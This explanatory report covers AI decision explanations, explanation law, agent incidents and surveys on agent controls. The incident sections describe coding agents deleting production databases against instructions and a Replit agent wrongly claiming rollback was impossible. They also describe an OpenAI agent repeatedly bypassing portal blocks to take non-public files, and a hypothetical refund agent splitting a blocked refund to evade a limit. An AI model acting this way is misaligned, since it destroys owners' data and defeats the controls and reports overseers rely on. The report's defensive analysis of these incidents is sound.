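Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified the rejection by saying the applicant's debt was too high for their income, and the approval by saying the applicant's good credit outweighed the same level of debt. It cited religion in neither case. Over 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

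The effects that the models did not mention ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method flagged 34 of the 40 secret biases and, correctly, none of the 40 open ones.

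The loan and university applications were synthetic, and changing a name or a sentence may change more than the intended attribute. The model that checked the reasoning agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. "Bias" here means only a consistent shift in decisions, which may or may not be unfair. Companies now have newer models than the seven in the study, and these may behave differently. Still, the loan example is a warning, because anyone who read only one of the two explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

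Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking whether explanations help an observer to predict what a model will do next. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other models saw the first case and the answer, and then predicted the answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

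NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations also helped the predictors more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and gave a preference against active measures as the reason, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

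The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can be informative on average and still be wrong about the case a customer is complaining about. Both studies tested models on simple yes-or-no decisions, so neither measured how well an agent explains a long series of actions. For now, a company can reasonably use a model's stated reasons as a lead to investigate, but it shouldn't present them to a customer as established fact.

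### Rerunning the decision with one thing changed

Suppose a customer asks for a $150 refund for headphones that arrived broken. The amount is under the limit, but the second model, which reviews doubtful claims, rejects the request, and its stated reason is the lack of a photo. The shop can test that reason by running the decision again with a photo attached and nothing else changed. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the general method of changing the stated deciding factor and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies.

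If the model approves the claim once a photo is added, the stated reason has passed the test. If it still refuses, the missing photo was at most part of the reason. A true reason may not be the only one, so the shop should also change details the model didn't mention, such as the customer's name or spelling.

A fair test needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, the customer's messages, every document and order record the model retrieved, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. During the test, the gateway has to return stored tool results instead of calling the live systems, because the order history may have changed and a rerun of the refund agent could send a real payment. Providers also retire old models, after which nobody can rerun the original decision, so it is safer to test a contested decision within weeks than to wait for a court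 case.

A single rerun can mislead, because a model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose the model refuses the headphones claim 70% of the time, with or without the photo. If the shop runs each version once, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the model refuses without the photo and approves with it. The shop would then wrongly conclude that the photo mattered.

Twenty runs of each version would give a much better idea. If the model refused 14 times without the photo and six times with it, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. Detecting an influence of a few percentage points takes far more runs, so it makes more sense to look for small influences in a regular audit of many cases than in response to one complaint.

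Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same task in 50 different wordings. Its answers were stable except in cases close to the boundary between the two outcomes. Customers may well contest these borderline cases more often, so repeated runs are most useful there.

It would take less work to ask the model what would have changed its decision, but the same study found that models answer this badly. Seven models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease, then named a change to the input that would have reversed each prediction. When asked for the smallest such change, they mostly gave answers that failed on a rerun. For income, only 36% of the proposed changes worked, and across all three tasks the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time. When asked for any change that would work, they nearly always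 gave one, but many were trivial. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 named the largest possible house in 46% of cases. A company that wants to know the smallest change that would reverse a decision should find it by rerunning the decision with different inputs.

### From reason code to plain language

When a rule refuses a refund, the log already contains a reason code, so the shop doesn't need a model to explain the refusal. The shop can write one sentence for each code and let ordinary software fill in the order number and amount. For example, `SHOP_LIMIT_EXCEEDED` becomes "Refunds of $200 or more need a manager's approval." If a language model writes the message instead, it may add a reason that isn't in the log.

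An accurate explanation can still be incomplete. The engine stops at the first broken rule, so a customer who fixes one problem may run into another they weren't told about. Some codes are also too vague to translate. In Uchibeke's sample refund policy, a refund whose stated reason isn't on the accepted list gets the code `oap.blocked_pattern`. If a shop translated this as "We detected a suspicious pattern", it would be accusing an honest customer of fraud.

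The log of the split refund can produce quite different explanations for different readers. The customer could receive this one straight after the block:

> We haven't refunded the $450 you asked for on order 7731, because refunds of $200 or more need a manager's approval. We haven't decided whether you're owed the money. You can ask a manager to review your request by replying to this message.

By the time a manager looks at the case, the agent has sent the three smaller refunds:

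> At 14:02:11 the refund agent proposed a $450 refund on order 7731, and the gateway blocked it because it was over the limit. Eight seconds later the agent began to refund the same order in three payments of $150, so the customer has the full $450 without anyone's approval. The limit applies to each refund separately. Could you check whether we owed the money, and whether we need a limit on the total per order?

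An auditor needs the details that make it possible to check the finding:

> In session 518, refund-agent 2.1, acting for customer 88, called `issue_refund` for $450 on order 7731. The request was denied before execution under Refund rules 3, with code SHOP_LIMIT_EXCEEDED (record 1). The agent then requested three refunds of $150 on the same order, each marked as a retry of record 1, and all three were allowed and paid (records 2 to 7). None of the four decisions had an approver. All four follow Refund rules 3, which set no limit on the total per order. The log does not establish why the agent split the refund.

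The explanation given to the customer leaves out the policy version and the exact times, which would not help them contest the refusal. If the shop wrote to the customer a day later, it would also have to mention the three payments, or the message would be misleading.

A customer who is told about the $200 limit learns which refunds go through without a manager and can ask for the money in parts. The shop could hide the figure, but that would make it harder for the customer to spot a mistake, such as a refusal of a $150 refund. The rule on totals would make it much less risky to disclose the limit.

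### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the decision's significance and likely consequences.

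A company can't always avoid these rules by having someone else make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Article 22 may also apply when a manager approves whatever the agent recommends.

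The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit was very good. The court ruled that a person in her position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and a company can't refuse to explain a result on the grounds that its system is too complex.

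The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

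A model's invented account of its reasons, however clear, would probably not meet the "actually applied" standard. Models are also poor at naming the changes that would have reversed their decisions, so a company that follows the court's suggestion needs to rerun the decision rather than just ask the model.

Refusing a $450 refund probably doesn't affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, especially if a manager can still approve the refund. But a small sum doesn't necessarily rule out Article 22, since the phone contract cost only €10 a month.

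Article 22 may change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the European Commission has proposed that the article no longer work as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this proposal. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current text applies until the negotiations produce a new law.

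Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if it wasn't fully automated. The right covers decisions that a company bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a recruitment tool, unless the system helps to run critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

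The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the July amendment postponed the main duties of a different chapter, so Article 86 appears to apply already. But it depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so a company might argue that nobody can use the right until 2 December 2027. A bank or recruiter that prepares its explanations now won't have to rely on that argument.

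### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards isn't specific enough.

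Lenders have the same duty to explain a credit denial whether a person or an AI model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination, not the notices that explain denials.

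The American duty is narrower than the European one in that a lender must name the factors that counted against the applicant but, according to the official commentary on Regulation B, doesn't have to explain how or why they did. The reasons must be the real ones, so a lender that copied them from a model's own account of its decision would be taking a legal risk. In the loan example above, such a notice would have named the applicant's debt even if the sentence about religion had tipped the decision.

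### Do explanations help people to catch mistakes?

An explanation can make a wrong decision more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined accuracy of the person and the system.

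Vasconcelos and colleagues had better results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which covers five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made an answer much easier to check. Both studies predate today's agents, but the difference between them probably still matters. A manager can check "This would bring refunds on the order to $300" against the payment ledger in a few seconds, but "The customer's account seems credible" gives the manager nothing to check.

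A quick appeal to someone with the power to pay may help the customer more than a good explanation. Comparing outcomes can also reveal problems that individual explanations hide. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion on loan decisions only by comparing decisions across thousands of applications, and a lender could run similar tests without asking its model for reasons.

The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand why it went against them. This requires less than a full account of what happened inside the model. The customer needs to know which rule and which facts decided the case, so that they can say which of them is wrong.

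Appeals also miss mistakes that customers don't contest. Suppose the shop refuses 1,000 refunds in a month, 50 customers appeal, and managers reverse 20 of those refusals. A manager could estimate how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample of 100. If five of those were wrong, the shop probably made nearly 50 mistakes among the 950, more than twice as many as the appeals uncovered.

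## What do incidents with company agents show about missing or failed controls?

An agent with access to a company's live database can do far more damage in a single call than by wrongly refusing a refund, which harms one customer and can usually be corrected. Three of the four incidents below involve coding agents used by businesses, and the fourth involves an unreleased model that OpenAI was training. Most of the public evidence comes from customers who lost data or companies whose agents were involved, and both have an interest in how the incidents are described.

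### Replit: a rule that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025 SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

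Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent was working in development, where programmers try things out, when it deleted data from the live production database. He called this "unacceptable" and said that it should never be possible.

A policy engine could have stopped the deletion with a simple rule that denied any command to change the live database during a freeze. But the engine doesn't read the conversation, so the freeze would have to be a setting it could read. The engine would also need a way to distinguish the live database from test databases, because coding agents routinely delete test data and blocking those deletions would disrupt ordinary work.

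Replit's main remedy was to separate development and production databases automatically. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, regardless of its instructions or whether it follows them. Fortune (2025) also lists improvements to the rollback system, which restores an earlier saved version, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

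The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The agent may have made up its answer or lacked information about the feature. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

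Outsiders know the sequence of events mainly from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's replies. Together with Masad's statement, these are good evidence that the agent deleted live data despite an instruction, but much weaker evidence of why it did so.

### PocketOS: a key that could do more than its owner knew

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in 2026. The agent deleted them in nine seconds with one call to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

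According to *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task. It searched local files, found an access token with broad powers and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Railway's system deleted the backups along with the volume.

At least three barriers could have prevented this. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions, but it broke them. The token could have been limited to the job PocketOS had created it for, but nobody at the company had realised it allowed deletions. Railway could also have asked for confirmation. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Crane's complaint that there was no such step, not even a request to type "DELETE".

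A check could easily have recognised a request to delete a volume, but it is hard to decide where to put the check. A gateway at PocketOS would have missed the call, because the agent sent it straight to Railway with a key it had found. Only Railway was certain to receive the call, and it couldn't easily tell an agent's mistake from a deletion the customer wanted. A confirmation would have helped only if it had gone to a person by a separate route, because an agent can also type "DELETE".

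Railway reportedly responded by adding a delay before deletions take effect. The delay gives the owner time to notice a mistaken deletion and makes it easy to reverse, without anyone having to judge the request. It causes some inconvenience to customers who do want their data deleted.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he calls a "written confession", which listed the safety rules it had violated and said it had guessed instead of checking. The list suggests that the rules were in the model's context when it wrote the confession, but an explanation that a model gives afterwards doesn't establish why it deleted the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. Railway's own record of the call, with its time and the token used, would be much better evidence.

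Crane first reported the loss of three months of reservations. Like Lemkin's data, it turned out to be recoverable.

### Kiro: a dispute over the cause

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that errors involving Amazon's own AI tools had led to two outages in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers allowed Kiro, an AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

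Amazon disputes this account. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon calls the December disruption an "extremely limited event" that affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon considers the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

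Amazon also says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if that incident happened in another part of Amazon.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, and the Financial Times also reports that engineers gave Kiro the freedom to act. Amazon is right that anyone with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show whether an engineer making the change by hand would have done so. To find out, Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents make destructive changes given the same access and similar tasks.

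Amazon adds that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action. Two different failures are consistent with that default. If Kiro asked and an engineer agreed, the approval prompt failed, as such prompts often do, and the remedy is a better prompt or a more careful reviewer. If somebody had turned the prompts off, no person reviewed the change, and the remedy is to limit who can turn them off.

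A rule could require a second person's approval before a human or agent deletes a live environment. Amazon responded similarly by introducing mandatory peer review for production access, which would be reasonable whichever account of the incident is correct.

Amazon reviews its incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, so its engineers probably know the sequence of commands and approvals. Outsiders have to weigh the company's summary against anonymous sources, and even a complete log would do little to settle the public dispute unless they could read it too.

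### The Medicare portal: a breach that nobody noticed for weeks

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, and it didn't have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Unlike the agents in the other three cases, it wasn't doing a customer's work.

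OpenAI published its account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) carries much of it. The model was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had difficulty finding the figure, it got into the non-public part of the service. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

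The rule was partly in the task, which called for public information, and partly in the portal's access controls. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. So there was a check outside the agent, but the agent could bypass it. The portal was an old system, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

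A list of permitted websites would not have prevented the breach, because the agent had a good reason to visit the portal. A rule restricting types of action would have done better, because a research agent needs to read pages but does not need to run commands or write files on someone else's server. But the request that first gains access may look much like an ordinary query, so a check on the agent's side could miss it.

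OpenAI took the blunter step of blocking live internet access in these research environments. It now gives the models stored copies of web pages, so a model can't send anything to the real site. The stored copies may be out of date or may not include the page a model needs.

The same review found activity on other Australian sites where it was unclear what agents were allowed to access, and a policy check can't enforce a limit that the data's owner hasn't clearly set. On a Victorian Department of Health reporting system, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says how much of this should have been accessible depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system.

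#### Recorded in June, found in August

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. By then its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had begun to search its earlier training and evaluation activity for other victims. OpenAI therefore had the records that revealed the breach, but nobody had checked them for victims until that search.

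OpenAI's detection latency, as Nian and colleagues define it, may have been short, since someone reading the record could have found the breach on the first day. Detection was delayed because no person or software was reading the record. A company that wants to know how quickly it would catch a breach has to measure the time until somebody finds out.

Australia had not detected the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI notified the government only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Services Australia reported it to the national cyber security centre five days later.

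The account of the incident also grew over time. An OpenAI spokesperson first said that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". The statement of 28 September added the files themselves, the credentials and the writing of new files. Australia's deputy prime minister described the activity on the other sites as "entirely normal" before OpenAI disclosed the exposed key. Early descriptions of an incident are often incomplete even when the logs are good, because reviewing them takes time.

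OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave an Australian parliamentary committee some evidence for this in October. He said real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but the monitoring still didn't prevent the hack.

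### Which controls would have helped?

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Live database deleted, later recovered | Live database and backups deleted, later recovered | One service interrupted for a reported 13 hours | Non-public files and credentials retrieved |
| Where the rule was | Instructions | Instructions | Approval by default, access rights | Task, portal's access controls |
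| Could a simple rule recognise the action? | Yes, if it knew which database was live | Yes, but only the host was sure to see the call | Yes | Only partly |
| Main public evidence | Customer's posts, chief executive's confirmation | Customer's post, agent's own account | Anonymous sources, Amazon's statement | OpenAI's review, government statements |
| Main change | Separate databases | Delay before deletion | Peer review for production access | No live internet access, real-time alarms |

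A simple rule would probably have stopped the three destructive actions, because software can easily recognise the deletion of a live database or environment. The rule has to be enforced at a point the call must pass through, which for PocketOS was the hosting company. Instructions to the model are not enough, because both Lemkin and Crane had them in place and the agents ignored them.

Narrower access would have helped in all four cases, and it requires less foresight than writing a rule for each dangerous action. Replit could have kept development work away from live data without predicting that an agent would delete data during a freeze. Most of the changes the companies made were to access, review or recovery, and none of those described here was a better-worded instruction.

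To narrow its own agent's access, the shop could look for every key the agent might find, including keys in files that nobody meant it to read.

The lasting damage from the two database deletions depended on backups. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't access it, and the PocketOS deletion removed the database and its backup at once. Practising a recovery in advance also helps, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to find out whether one is possible.

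Faster detection would have made the biggest difference in the Medicare case. An alarm in June could have stopped any further activity and let the Australian government fix the flaw months earlier. Faster detection would hardly have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

### What single cases cannot show

Accidents that a control prevents rarely become news. If a gateway had refused to delete PocketOS's volume, the result would have been a line in a log. News reports are therefore a poor guide to how often controls work, and they can make a good control look bad. Suppose 1,000 companies have a check that blocks 90% of destructive actions, and 50 companies have no check. If an agent at each company attempts one destructive action, there will be 100 accidents at companies with the check and 50 at companies without it. Someone who counted only the accidents would conclude that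 the check was useless or harmful, although it cut the risk at each company by 90%.

Some failures are never discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because a different incident led it to search its records, and it is now reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic told the same parliamentary inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Such searches are more informative than individual stories because they also count the cases where nothing went wrong. But both companies were searching their own records, and a search can miss failures it was not designed to detect.

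It is also hard to know what an agent would have done after a rule blocked a command, because it may have tried something else. The agent on the Medicare portal kept going after several refusals, much as the hypothetical refund agent split its $450 refund. So it is safer to say that a rule would have stopped the deletion of a particular volume than that it would have saved the company's data.

Before the PocketOS deletion, "Agents may not delete storage volumes" was less obvious than it looks now. It was one of hundreds of possible rules, each of which takes time to write and might block legitimate work. A company also can't write a specific rule about a danger it doesn't know exists, and nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete anything. Default denial would have blocked the deletion without anyone knowing what the token could do, but only if the agent's call had gone through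 the gateway.

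## Do organisations with these controls have fewer security incidents?

Organisations that limit what their AI systems can access report far fewer security incidents than those that don't, according to the surveys that compare them. But access limits are a different control from decision logs and pre-execution policy checks, and nobody seems to have published a study comparing similar organisations with and without those two. Security companies also paid for most of the surveys. The surveys give a rough idea of how common the controls are, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the controls work.

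### How common are the controls?

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Global Security Mag reports that 34% of these organisations evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. Most of the others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions granted earlier. Some of the 34% may not check the details of a call, because a system that confirms an agent may issue refunds but ignores the amount would also count. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, adds that 46% could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's previous 30 days.

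The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, collected 418 survey responses online in January 2026. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11% of respondents automatically block the action, 38% require a person to approve it and 24% require a log entry. Blocking and requiring approval can both stop an action before it runs, so up to 49% may have some form of pre-execution check. Token Security, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

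*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, whose software limits connections between systems. In the survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI. Most (62%) agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

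In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace the full path of all their agents, from the instruction through the tools to the outcome. This is much lower than Illumio's 49%, probably mostly because Salt asked a stricter question. Salt also asked how long it would take to determine everything a specific agent did yesterday. For 15.7% it would take minutes, and for 64.5% hours or days of manual work. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that started to behave unexpectedly. Salt sells security for the interfaces that agents call, and its sample covered more than 380 organisations, according to ITmedia (2026).

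The consultancy BCG has less to gain from a particular product, but its sample is small. In BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), 70 practitioners answered a question about controls on AI systems. Among their organisations, 23% used agent monitoring and logging, and 17% used guardrails on agents' actions. Roughly another third were piloting each control.

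Even among large companies that answered a survey about AI agents, only a minority keep complete logs or block agents' actions automatically.

### What the surveys count as an incident

In the same surveys, between half and three quarters of respondents reported at least one incident. Another survey, of 501 American IT and security leaders, produced the highest figure. Hinton (2026), in *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, describes the survey's definition of an incident as broad and notes that IRONSCALES, which commissioned the survey, sells the AI-powered email security that its report recommends first.

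| Survey | What respondents reported for the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IRONSCALES | An agent acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content | 77% (57% confirmed) |
| Illumio | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% |
| EMA for Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope (no period given) | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | An incident related to an AI agent | 65% |
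| Salt Security | An agent took an action nobody intended, expected or authorised, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |

EMA's 65% consists of 29% with measurable damage and 36% with a near-miss that somebody caught in time. A working policy check produces near-misses. If the hypothetical shop's gateway blocks a $450 refund, the shop learns that its agent tried to exceed its limit and can truthfully report an out-of-scope action. A shop without a gateway pays the $450 and, if it never notices, reports nothing. A survey that combines near-misses with damage can therefore make a good control look ineffective.

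### Teleport's 76% and 17%

*The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (Teleport, 2026) found that 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed had or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that followed the principle of least privilege. Teleport, which sells software that manages access to computer systems, hired a research firm to interview 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025. Teleport describes the difference as 4.5 times fewer incidents, but the survey measured the share of organisations with an incident, not the number of incidents.

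Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but the overall rate of 59% makes it possible to estimate them. If x is the number of organisations with too much access,

0.76x + 0.17(205 − x) = 0.59 × 205

which gives an x of about 146. The other group then has about 59 organisations, and its 17% represents about ten of them. Even with groups of this size, chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap. Other explanations are harder to dismiss.

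Companies with more agents may both grant more access and have more incidents. If each agent has a 5% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its access, a company with four agents has a 19% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁴), and a company with 28 agents has a 76% chance. These rates are almost the same as Teleport's, although access has no effect in this example. Differences of this size between companies are realistic. In EMA's survey, more than 43% of organisations ran between six and 20 agents and nearly 40% ran more than 20, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).

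Industry could also explain part of the gap. Teleport found incident rates of 84% in financial services and 36% in media and entertainment. The company says access predicted incidents better than industry did, but its report compares one factor at a time. A comparison between banks that restrict access and banks that don't would be more convincing.

An incident can also change how a company answers the question about access. PocketOS might have described its agents' access as appropriate the week before an agent deleted its database, and as excessive the week after. Companies with equally powerful tokens but no accident would stay in the least-privilege group, making the control look more effective than it is. Companies that tighten access after an incident have the opposite effect, because they report both least privilege and an incident.

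Companies are poor judges of their own access controls. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents' access to the task. Teleport's definition of "least privilege" may also be loose. Its published question compares an AI system's access with what a person in the same job would get, and 70% of respondents said the AI system had more. That is close to the 71% implied by the group sizes above, so the "least privilege" group probably includes every company whose AI had no more access than an employee, which can still be far more than a single task requires.

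The comparison also counts suspected incidents. Of Teleport's respondents, 35% had confirmed an incident and 24% only suspected one. If all the suspected cases were in the group with too much access, the confirmed rates would be about 42% for that group and 17% for the other. Organisations with too much access would then be 2.5 times as likely to have had a confirmed incident, compared with 4.5 times when suspected incidents are included.

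In the same survey, organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for those that were neutral or not confident. The confident organisations may have deployed more AI, or they may have better monitoring and detect more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that confidence itself causes incidents. Teleport leaves the cause of this gap open, and it could reasonably have done the same for its finding on access.

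Narrower access very likely prevents some incidents, but Teleport's survey doesn't measure how many. It also can't separate the effect of narrower access from that of logs or policy checks.

### What IBM's 92% needs

IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five had a breach that involved an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those organisations lacked proper AI access controls.

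The 92% is hard to interpret without the share of all organisations that lack such controls. If that share were also 92%, organisations with AI-related breaches would be no different from the rest in this respect. IBM also reports that 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which suggests that 60% did not. The table applies both figures to 1,000 organisations, 200 of which had an AI-related breach.

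| | Without access controls | With access controls |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 600 | 400 |
| AI-related breaches | 184 | 16 |
| Breach rate | 30.7% | 4.0% |

Organisations without the controls would have about 7.7 times the risk:

(0.92 / 0.60) / (0.08 / 0.40) ≈ 7.7

This assumes that both questions measure the same thing, but their wording differs. An organisation can use some access controls and still say it lacks proper ones, especially after a breach has exposed the gaps. The ratio would fall to 3.8 if 75% of organisations lacked proper controls, and to 2.0 if 85% did.

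The sample is also a problem because it contains only organisations that had a breach. Suppose 5% of companies have an AI-related breach, whether or not they use AI access controls. Companies with the controls are mostly large, and 45% of them have some other kind of breach, compared with 15% of companies without the controls. In a sample of breached companies, AI-related breaches would then account for 10% of cases with the controls (5 out of 50) and 25% without (5 out of 20). The controls would appear to cut the risk by more than half, even though they had no effect. With different assumptions, the same kind of sample could hide a real benefit.

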